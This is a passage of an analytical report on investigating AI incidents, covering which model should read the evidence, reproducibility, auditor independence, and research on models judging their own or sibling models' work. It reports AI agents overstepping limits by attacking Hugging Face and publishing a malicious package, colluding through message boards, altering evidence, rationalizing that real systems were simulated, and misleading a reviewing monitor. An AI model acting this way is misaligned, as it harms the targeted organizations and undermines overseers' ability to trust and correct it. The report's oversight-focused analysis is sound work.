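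A more ordinary possibility is that the model gives slanted answers. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capability, hijacking and safeguards, but not slant or planted behavior, so an investigator cannot cite it as proof that the model is neutral or as evidence that it is biased.

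The risk of slant depends on whom the evidence involves. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked Hugging Face, which has no obvious connection to Chinese politics, so the main reason to suspect a slant would be commercial rivalry between Z.ai and OpenAI. The only important finding that later proved wrong was about the agents' motive, and a simpler explanation for that error is that Hugging Face did not have the chains of thought that Wijk and colleagues read. The concern would be much stronger if the evidence pointed to a Chinese agency or to Z.ai.

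An investigator can test for slant by replacing the names of companies and countries with neutral labels, running the analysis again and comparing the findings. Swapping the names with each other is a stronger test. If the model classifies the same commands as an attack when they come from an American address and as routine maintenance when they come from a Chinese one, the investigator has found a bias that matters. Adding a few invented events to the log also helps, because the investigator knows what the model should report about them. Neither test would reliably find a planted trigger.

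Closed models raise the same doubts, since outsiders cannot inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic trained theirs. With open weights, researchers can at least study the parameters and reproduce suspicious results for as long as they like.

### Letting someone else rerun the analysis

A provider can update or retire a hosted model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat an analysis that used it. Downloaded weights stay the same, so a court's expert or the accused developer could load the same file years later, give it the same evidence and see whether it produces the same findings.

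They would need much more than the model's name. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests dropped by 5 to 10 percent without a particular prompt that Z.ai recommends. It also attributes the difference between its own results and other evaluators' on one software test to prompts, supporting software and limits on tokens. An investigator who wants others to be able to repeat the work should save:

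- the weights file and its fingerprint, including which quantized version it is
- the evidence exactly as the model received it, with the order and boundaries of the chunks
- every prompt, including the standing instructions
- the tools the model could use and what they returned
- the software that ran the model, its version, and the type of processor
- the sampling settings and the random seed, the number that determines the random choices
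- the model's complete output, including from runs that the investigator discarded

The sampling settings matter because a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Z.ai used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, for most of its published tests. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but small rounding differences between processors can still change which token it picks when two are nearly tied, and that can change the rest of the answer.

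A second run will therefore rarely match the first word for word, and a mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of flagging a certain kind of log entry each time it reads one. The probability that two independent runs agree on such an entry is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, so they will disagree on almost one in five. Comparing counts and conclusions across several runs is more useful than comparing the text of two. If the investigator reports from the start how much the results varied, the other side will have less to exploit.

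Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but outsiders cannot rerun Hugging Face's analysis because the company published only representative commands, with credentials, internal hostnames and other details removed for good security reasons. noze notes that independent forensic confirmation was still missing at the end of July. Hugging Face could make that confirmation possible by letting an outside expert run the same model on the full log, on its premises. But if the model misread an entry the first time, it may well misread it again.

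### Preparing before an incident

Four days after Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model ready, two of its staff, Boudier and Enrique Hernández Calabrés, published a guide to setting one up, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026). Lee also advises having a model ready rather than relying on a provider to grant special permission: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is."

Hugging Face has a commercial stake in this advice, and so does Mari DeGrazia, who makes a similar case and teaches a course on using local models in forensics. But in *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia also argues against relying only on local models, and recommends workflows that can switch between a local and a commercial model as the job requires. Writing prompts and programs for both takes little extra work, and an organization that does so will lose less time if either model becomes unavailable.

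To prepare, the organization needs clean machines outside its normal network, a verified copy of the weights, and someone who has started the model before. It should also rehearse on a log from an old attack that it already understands, and include scrambled messages like those at Hugging Face. The rehearsal will show whether the model refuses, how fast it processes the log, and which mistakes it tends to make. The organization should repeat the rehearsal whenever it changes the model or the quantization.

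### Options for a smaller budget

A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked what a victim without a server full of expensive processors should do, and whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, would be enough. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks with plenty of room for forensic work. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 should fit in their memory with at most about 135 GB to spare, but the Sparks are much slower than a large server. They would suit an investigator who can leave a job running overnight better than one trying to stop an intruder.

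Nobody in the exchange answered the question about Qwen. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 14 GB of memory at 4 bits, which fits on a single good graphics card. An organization could reasonably try it on narrow tasks whose results a person can check, such as extracting network addresses or explaining one command at a time, but should not trust it to explain the whole attack unless it has done well in a rehearsal.

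Renting processors is often the best compromise. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers. At an illustrative price of $5 per processor per hour, eight processors would cost $6,720 for a week. Renting is less private than owning the machines, because the evidence would be on the cloud company's hardware. But the investigator still chooses the model and controls its settings, and the requests don't pass through a model provider's filter. Suitable processors may not be available at short notice, so the organization should open the account and test the setup in advance. It should also keep the account's credentials away from the systems an intruder might reach.

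An organization that cannot do even this can hire a forensic firm that already runs its own model. It should ask which model the firm uses, whose machines it runs on, and whether the firm will hand over the prompts and outputs at the end. Several small organizations, such as hospitals or local governments, could also share one prepared server, as long as each one's evidence stays separate and they agree in advance who goes first if an attack hits several at once.

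## Independence and conflicts of interest

An investigation can lose its independence because of who leads it, who chooses the evidence, who made the investigating model, or who runs that model. An investigator who self-hosts a model may still depend on the developer for the evidence.

### Four points where independence can fail

Whoever leads an investigation sets its questions and decides what to publish. Suppose OpenAI's staff had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by themselves, with access to every transcript and using an outside company's model on rented machines. They could still have chosen not to ask whether OpenAI should have stopped the ExploitGym run after the alert in June, and nothing would have prompted the model to raise it.

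Whoever chooses the evidence limits what any model can find. On their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had records of only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. A rival's model on the investigators' own machines would have had the same incomplete set, and could have misinterpreted the name "PHASEONE" as they did. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide the missing records, since it helped measure the gap and then filled most of it.

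An investigation can have a conflict of interest solely because of who made the model it uses. Hugging Face used a Z.ai model on its own machines to analyze its own logs. If the attacking agents had turned out to be Z.ai's, Hugging Face would have been relying on the suspect's model to interpret the evidence, even though Z.ai could not see or change the work.

Whoever runs a model can change its behavior without changing its parameters, by adding hidden instructions, turning on filters or limiting its speed. They may also be able to read the investigators' questions. If OpenAI had run GLM-5.2 on its own machines for the visiting investigators, it would have had all of these powers, even though the model came from outside the company. OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit for GPT-5.6 Sol tenfold over three visits, which helped them a great deal but also shows how much the pace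 of their work depended on the company.

| Investigation | Who led it | Who chose the evidence | Who made the model | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | The victim | Z.ai | The victim |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Outsiders, on questions agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI, partly at the outsiders' request | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's second scan | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

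Hugging Face was independent of OpenAI at all four points, but it had its own stake. A company that has just suffered a break-in has reasons to describe the attacker as formidable and the damage as limited. An outside investigator would want to check Hugging Face's account too.

### A company's stake and a model's bias

Conflicts of interest belong to people and organizations. OpenAI could lose customers or face lawsuits because of what an investigation finds. GPT-5.6 Sol can't lose customers or be sued, but its training may still lead it to interpret some kinds of evidence too leniently.

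A model can be biased without its user having a conflict of interest, and the reverse is also true. Investigators with no stake in the outcome may use a biased model in good faith and publish its mistakes, while a company with a large stake could ask an accurate model only the questions whose answers it expects to like. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent it was reading about. This is a bias, but nobody has shown that it is stronger for OpenAI's agents than for others.

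A financial or personal stake in the outcome and a model's bias need different remedies. Disclosure, recusal and contracts can limit the influence of a person or company with a stake, but they don't address a model's bias. Investigators have to look for bias by testing the model on cases where they know the right answer. Those tests don't reduce any stake that the company running the inquiry has in the outcome.

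### METR's terms at OpenAI

On July 29, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed in a post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question is fair, but the answer was likely to help OpenAI somewhat, because tasks that cannot be solved give agents a reason to cheat.

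The agreement's omissions matter more than OpenAI's additions. METR's post had also proposed asking whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The agreement did not cover these questions, OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Readers can therefore learn a lot about the agents from the investigators' report, but very little about the company that ran them. For example, the June alert fell within the agreed period, but the investigators had no mandate to judge how OpenAI responded to it.

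OpenAI also chose the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Those reasons are sensible for an inquiry into that attack. But the dates excluded the events that raised the hardest questions about OpenAI's supervision: agents' use of message boards since May, and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

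METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Credits are a weaker inducement than cash because an organization cannot pay salaries with them. But they did affect the choice of model, because they were for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could use that model for free, but would have needed funding and OpenAI's permission to use another.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. When it did, OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to tell readers that something was missing. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

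METR discloses in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. The investigators write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote does not identify the judgment calls, so readers cannot tell whether they affected only minor wording or the prominence of an important finding.

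METR has a conflict of interest even without any payment, because it depends on future access that every developer it investigates can withhold. Refusing fees does not reduce this conflict, and neither would more funding.

### The case against METR, and its defense

METR's critics mostly object to its personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Some critics add that people at METR are close to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded and worked on AI safety.

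METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing rebuts the charge that the investigator was judging a spouse's company, but leaves open whether the same person should take part in the next inquiry at OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials also defended the ties in general, saying that the field is small and that people who have worked at a leading lab know best how to test its models. Both points are true and are reasons to hire such people, but they don't show that these people are independent of their former colleagues.

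*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Part of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts lab staff. The lack of authority seems the most serious of these problems, because METR could move offices and hire more people but would still need each company to grant it access.

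Another objection is to OpenAI's conduct rather than METR's. A company that sets restrictive terms can still say that independent researchers have investigated it, and some of the public will take "independent" to mean that the investigators could look wherever they liked. On this view, outsiders should refuse such terms, or lawmakers should force companies to accept an investigation once an incident is serious enough.

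The best evidence in METR's favor is what it managed to publish. METR reported that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was badly incomplete, that agents had altered some of the evidence, and that the investigating model might have deceived the people using it. OpenAI allowed METR to publish these findings and twice invited the investigators back to address gaps they had identified in their drafts. The newsletter Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to make this level of detail public. If METR had insisted on better terms and OpenAI had refused, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and whose claims they did not check.

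That is a defense of METR's decision to accept the terms, but not of the terms themselves. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, told Curi that public disclosure by AI companies is good but depends only on their goodwill, which he does not think is enough. An arrangement that depends on goodwill is most likely to fail when a company has the most to hide.

### Haste or self-interest at Anthropic

Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows how hard it is to tell whether a conflict of interest has affected a finding. On July 30, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test setup and said Claude had "arguably reasonably" believed the systems it attacked were simulated. It also compared itself favorably with OpenAI, saying that Claude had gone through an open connection instead of breaking out of a sandbox, that Anthropic had found the incidents by looking for them, and that its newest model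 had stopped once it realized its target was real.

Six weeks later, Anthropic instead blamed misalignment in its models. It said it had relied on Claude's stated beliefs earlier because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The comparison with OpenAI also looked weaker. When researchers restarted the newest model from earlier points in its run, it kept attacking in most cases, so Anthropic now thinks the model's original decision to stop may have been luck.

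The dates support Anthropic's explanation. It published its July post only a week after starting its review, and it also had to contact the affected organizations in that time. The later work included restarting models with edited evidence and examining their internal activity, which would have been hard to finish in a week. In July, Anthropic also warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It published the harsher account itself, before any outside investigator had forced it to.

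But haste does not explain why Anthropic gave a verdict at all, since it could have disclosed the incidents in July and left the cause open. Its July post also contained evidence against that verdict. Early in the run, Claude Mythos 5 had written that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026.

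The main corrections also all went against Anthropic, which had found too few incidents, blamed the model too little, and given its newest model too much credit. If haste were the only cause, some mistakes might have been unfair to the company.

This pattern is suggestive, but each mistake also has a more innocent explanation. A search that misses things always undercounts. Mythos 5's chain of thought was the most obvious evidence of what it believed, and it repeatedly stated there that it was in a simulation. The same statements misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which had no reputation to protect, although it was also a Claude model. Someone with no stake could have made the same error by taking the reasoning in the transcript at face value.

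Both explanations therefore fit, and both may be partly true, because a company in a hurry may be more willing to accept a comforting answer. Anthropic certainly had a conflict of interest, since it was judging its own product, but it is much less clear that the conflict changed the finding. A fair test would be to give the July evidence to readers with no ties to the industry, tell some that the model was Anthropic's and others that it was a rival's, and compare their verdicts. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so someone could try this for one incident, although readers who followed the news might recognize it.

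The planned outside review helped in this case before it began. Staff found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic also knew by then that METR would read the same evidence, so it had a practical reason to correct its account first.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The agreement that Anthropic announced on September 9 gives METR more access and time than it had at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, compared with six days of visits at OpenAI, and Anthropic intends to allow as much time as METR thinks it needs. In July, Anthropic also said the review it was discussing would let METR run the relevant models, which the investigators could not do with OpenAI's research model. If the final agreement includes this, METR could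 repeat the experiments that changed Anthropic's mind.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on November 4. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December. The inquiry may have started later, or the two sides may have used their option to extend it. There also seems to be no public information about which model METR is using to read the transcripts. If it is Claude, this inquiry will have the same weakness as the one at OpenAI, because the developer's own model will be reading the evidence.

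METR has published other work on Anthropic since the agreement, under varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the dangers of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, without pay.

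| METR's work | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk report, October 20 | Could block publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor edits after feedback, with conclusions unchanged |
| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Test of Mythos 5.2, November 9 | Could review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |

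Anthropic removed nothing from the review, over which it had the most power, but removed a great deal from the assessment, over which it had less. The difference probably has more to do with the evidence than with Anthropic's attitude, because the review drew only on the risk report, while the assessment used internal information that could help competitors. Readers therefore need to know both what the contract allowed and what the company did to judge how far a company influenced a report. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

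Anthropic announced better terms on October 15, too late for the risk report review that METR had already taken on. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the team's reports. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that can read the evidence only with the company's own model depends on that company operationally in the ordinary sense, though Anthropic may have meant something narrower.

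### Whether a rival is neutral

Using a rival developer's model would remove the most obvious conflict, the developer's interest in protecting itself, but the rival may have a reason to harm the company under investigation. If OpenAI looks reckless, some of its customers may move to Anthropic or Google. Rivals can also share an interest in leniency, because strict new laws would hurt all of them and each may expect the others to investigate it one day.

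Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people doubt this would work, because the companies compete so fiercely. Anthropic's July post shows the difficulty on a small scale. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed how its own incidents differed, mostly to its own advantage. It was right about some of the differences, such as the open connection, but a company should not make a comparison that it benefits from.

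Investigators can use a rival company's model without putting the rival in charge. When a team at METR uses the model to read transcripts, the rival does not choose the questions or write the report. If the rival finished training the model before the incident, it also could not have trained the model to distort that particular case. The model could still generally tend to judge competitors harshly, but investigators can test for that by changing the company names in the evidence.

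A rival developer's opportunities to exploit an investigation that uses its model depend mostly on who runs the model. A rival that hosts the model could learn what the investigators are looking for or interfere with their work. If the investigators run an open-weight model themselves, its developer still has a stake in the result but almost no way to act on that interest.

Funding from a developer's rival can also create a conflict of interest. When Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, evaluates a developer's system, it discloses funding from that developer, its immediate competitors, and the employees of both. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that unrestricted personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent. If Transluce investigated OpenAI, the donations from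 Anthropic's employees would be at least as relevant as those from OpenAI's.

### What the rules for auditors would change

Financial auditors have faced similar problems for much longer. American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and the companies pay the auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 contains rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. A committee of directors from outside the company's management hires the auditor, the partner in charge must rotate off after five years, and the audit firm may not also keep the client's books or design its accounting systems.

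SE Gyges argues that METR's staff would often fail the independence test for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. American rules also bar a person from an audit team if their spouse sits on the client's board. Christiano was appointed after the OpenAI investigation, so his appointment would probably not have broken that rule at the time, but it would bar his spouse from the next investigation.

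METR is stricter about fees than an audit firm because it takes none from the companies for this work, but it is much weaker in other ways. A company that denies its auditor important records risks not getting a clean opinion, which can alarm its investors and regulator. A developer that denies METR its records may face only some criticism. Auditors also have detailed standards for judging accounts, while nobody has written comparable standards for deciding why an AI agent attacked a company.

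The audit rules would not settle the choice of an investigating model either, because they mostly concern people, money and services. But they do require auditors who rely on information produced by the client to test whether it is accurate and complete. Wijk and colleagues did something similar when they traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts. Investigators could apply the same principle to a developer's model by treating its output as client information that they have to test before relying on it.

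### What accident investigators do differently

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, has to rely on experts from the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to provide specialists, who help collect facts under the board's supervision. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The companies can propose conclusions, but they do not participate in the board's analysis, and the board alone determines the probable cause.

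Air & Space Magazine's *Reading The Wreckage* describes a class in which air crash investigators teach students to separate facts from interpretation. When a student suggests that a wrecked plane in a photograph overran the runway, the instructor tells the student to describe only what is visible and leave the interpretation to the board members.

An AI investigation could use the same division of labor. The developer's engineers would explain the logs, and the developer's model would search for passages and put events in order. The investigators would then use a different model, on machines they control, to help them judge what the passages mean. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have done the work it did best, such as reconstructing times, but it would have had less influence on questions about motive.

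Fact and interpretation are much harder to separate in a transcript than in a photograph. Listing every attempt to deceive requires a judgment about what counts as deception. Sol also rated the importance of each passage, and those ratings helped determine what the human investigators saw. A second model that received only Sol's selection would miss whatever Sol had left out, so it would need to search at least a random sample of the full transcripts.

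The board also has powers that METR lacks. It can subpoena records, take possession of wreckage and read flight recorders in its own laboratory. It needs the manufacturer's knowledge, but can do these things without the manufacturer's permission. METR could ask OpenAI for more data, but could not search the company's systems itself.

American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it less risky for companies to be candid with it. METR had to worry that a severe report would make developers less willing to invite it back. A public body with a right to investigate would not need an invitation, and some legal protection for its conclusions might encourage developers to cooperate fully. It would still need expertise, computing power and a capable model, and the best available model for the hardest transcripts might belong to the company under investigation.

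### The lack of a rule on the investigating model

No AI law or standard appears to govern which model may investigate an incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to investigate serious incidents. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. This protects some of the evidence, but the first investigation is still done by a company with a stake in the findings, and the Act does not restrict which AI tools the company uses.

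Voluntary standards deal mainly with the people and organizations involved. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires independent evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce's policy, written to meet that requirement, bars people from evaluating a developer that employs them or in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest. It also prohibits funding that would give a donor editorial control. Transluce may still accept computing credits, which it discloses. The policy does not prohibit using a developer's model to evaluate that developer.

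Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would increase the demand for investigators, who would still have to choose an AI model without an agreed rule. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to a deeper investigation of what drove the agents. In September, OpenAI published a voluntary plan for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for more complex cases.

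A useful first rule would extend existing disclosures to the investigating model. Investigators would name the exact model, its developer, who ran it, who paid for it and what other models they could have used. They would also state who selected the evidence and whether the developer could see their questions. Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of this without being required to, so others can criticize their arrangement in detail. Anthropic did not name the version of Claude that reviewed its 9.2 million transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was one of the models that had carried out the attacks.

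## Whether a developer's model should examine its sibling

When investigators disclose that a developer's model read the evidence about its sibling, readers must still decide how much to trust its findings. One worry is that two models with similar training will share blind spots, or that one will judge the other too leniently. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support part of that worry, but also suggest that the risk depends heavily on which related model reads the evidence and how investigators present it.

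| Investigating model | What it shares with the examined model | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The examined model, questioned partway through its own run | Its parameters and everything in the run so far | Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its transcript and asked it questions |
| A fresh copy of the examined model | Its parameters only | GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of other Sol agents |
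| A contemporary sibling | Usually much of its training data and methods | GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of OpenAI's research model |
| A successor | Some of its training, plus whatever the developer has changed | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 answered questions about Mythos 5's transcript |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Depends on how the developer removed them | METR and Redwood used a "rail-free" Sol for some of their analysis |

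Turning off an external filter doesn't change a model's biases, but training a new version to refuse less may also change how it describes an attack. Wijk and colleagues used both kinds of Sol, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of what the two found in the same transcripts.

The argument against using a sibling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models with shared training have shared tendencies.
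2. Those tendencies can distort what one model finds when it reads another's records.
3. People cannot check enough of the model's work to notice the distortion.
4. Therefore, investigators cannot safely rely on its findings.

### How alike siblings are

Shared training could lead two models to make the same mistake. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may incline its models to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. A sibling trained in the same environments might reach the same wrong conclusion from an ambiguous log, even if it had no inclination to protect the model it was examining.

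At OpenAI, agents running on two models, the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, joined the message board and the attack. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could help explain why the agents followed each other's requests. The investigators had no mandate to look into this.

But siblings can differ a lot. Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios to measure biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence or rules in whatever way lets it continue. It ran each scenario five times per model and had another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, though Mythos Preview, also an older model, averaged about 2.4. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each averaged less than 2.

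Anthropic also took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and gave it a wider range of exercises in appropriate behavior, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. That copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The two models were trained identically up to that point, yet they differed clearly on the tendency that matters most for explaining the incident. Sharing a developer is therefore a reason to test two models for a shared tendency, but it does not establish that they have one.

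### When a model judges its own actions

A model is most lenient toward an action it has just taken in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks such as repairing code and handling email. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Each model rated an action either in the conversation where it had taken it or in a new conversation, with the action pasted in for evaluation.

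In a new conversation, the models rated a randomly chosen working code repair above a randomly chosen faulty one 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when a model rated its repair in the turn after writing it, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the repair in a single answer. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for faulty repairs, where accurate ratings were most needed. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed an attacker's hidden instructions when it rated its work in the same conversation.

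Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when a different model had taken the action. Letting the model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

An investigator who has to use the examined model itself can therefore avoid most of this bias by giving it the transcript in a new conversation. However, Khullar and colleagues tested short exchanges, not runs of a thousand or more actions.

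Anthropic's experiments on the incident transcripts also suggest that a fresh copy of a model reads evidence better than the model did during the original run. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 its results one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent to be from real systems. Fresh copies of Anthropic's internal research model, shown the evidence from that model's run in the same way, judged 66 percent to be from the real internet. In the original run, the research model had judged 31 percent to be real, 38 percent simulated and 24 percent ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest.

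The gap was far wider for Mythos 5. Its reasoning during the incident treated only about 1 percent of the results as real, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27 percent. Part of the difference between the two models arises because Anthropic studied the research model during a period when it was debating whether the internet was real, while Mythos 5 barely debated it. The fresh copies also had an advantage because the researchers asked them directly whether the results were real. But even among the results it did classify, Mythos 5 recognized fewer than 2 percent as real.

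Mythos 5's answers to questions also changed during the run. Soon after the model committed to uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88 percent of its answers. That rate later fell almost to zero, and was still there when the model published the package. It then rose to about 40 percent after the software condensed the run's history for the second time. The model's parameters had not changed, so the difference must have come from its context.

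Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment 56 percent of the time.

An investigator should therefore treat such an interview as an experiment on the examined model. The answers help show how the model responds to different questions, but a single answer is weak evidence of why it acted.

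### When other Claude models answered for Mythos 5

Anthropic asked nine Claude models similar questions, including the ones that caused the incidents. It showed each model the transcripts as if that model had produced them, then asked whether the reasoning was biased and whether the systems were real.

Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23 percent of its answers on its own transcript. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in all or nearly all of theirs, both on that transcript and on those of the internal research model and Opus 4.7. A successor may therefore give a more candid account than the model that caused the incident.

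Mythos 5's low rate does not seem to come only from defending itself. On the research model's transcript, Mythos 5 admitted bias only 37 percent of the time, the same rate as Opus 4.8, which had not caused any of the incidents. In a separate set of questions, the research model always conceded at least some bias in its own reasoning, and conceded it fully in 60 percent of its answers.

Newer models are not always franker, either. Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos 5, admitted bias nearly every time on Mythos 5's transcript, although it was among the worst models in Anthropic's test of biased reasoning. A model can apparently recognize a fault it often commits itself. This weakens the argument that shared tendencies distort findings, because a tendency that affects how models act may not affect how they judge.

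These results measure willingness to admit bias, not accuracy. A model that agreed with every accusation would also score 100 percent, so a fair test would include transcripts with sound reasoning and count how often the model wrongly admitted bias. Mythos 5.1 had more trouble with the factual question of whether the systems were real. It acknowledged that they were about 65 percent of the time on Mythos 5's transcript and 79 percent on the research model's, so an investigator who relied on a single answer could easily get this wrong.

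Anthropic warns that a model's answers about another model's actions may not show how it would answer about its own. It also found that small changes in a question's wording affected the replies. Language models classified the replies, and Anthropic's staff could not check every classification. The classifiers were probably Claude models, so this step would also have involved models judging their siblings.

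Each of the nine models saw the transcript as its own earlier work, so none read it as an outsider. One reviewing system in Anthropic's tests did read a transcript from outside, and the examined model's reasoning persuaded it that the activity was acceptable.

### Whether models favor their relatives' work

Much of the research on favoritism uses a simpler task, in which models grade their own answers and those of others. Even there, bias is hard to measure, because a model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) estimates bias as the difference between a model's score for its own answer and a separate "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's real quality.

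*Play Favorites* (2025) also controls for quality, and it measures bias toward the grader's relatives as well as toward the grader itself. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, and GPT and Claude graders generally favored other models in their families. But two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

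Much of the apparent favoritism disappears under stricter tests. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used answers from similarly capable models as a baseline, so that a weak grader's ordinary mistakes would not count as favoritism. On mathematics problems, this removed nearly 99 percent of the measured preference on average. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, still had a preference of 20 percent, down from 54.1 percent. On multiple-choice questions across many subjects, seven of the 11 models still clearly preferred their own answers.

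Two later experiments disagree about whether models favor their own work when they cannot see who wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that the preference was no longer significant after accounting for the quality of the work and the strictness of each grader. Graders did, however, rate identical work differently depending on whether it was labeled as their own or another's.

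*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found the reverse. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked it, even when the names were hidden, and hiding them made a difference of only about 8 percent. A Qwen model did this although its answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of all judgments. Removing a developer's name from the evidence takes little effort and is worth doing, but an investigator can't assume that it removes the bias.

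Tests of preference between relatives have had mixed results. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models compared pieces of feedback, some of them written by smaller models from their own families. For each family, the measure of bias was:

family preference = win rate from the grader in the same family − average win rate from the other graders

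All the graders assessed the same work, so its quality should explain little of the difference between their scores. Gemma's preference for its relative was +3.80 percent and Llama's was +2.63 percent, but Qwen's was −2.78 percent, meaning it graded its relative more harshly than the other graders did.

For models that process images as well as text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports positive scores in nine of 12 pairings between different models based on Qwen. This is limited evidence of family favoritism, because if each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least nine would be positive about 7 percent of the time. In the medical study, graders also ranked their family's answers too high, but that calculation included each grader's ranking of its own answer, so the graders may not have favored the other model in their family.

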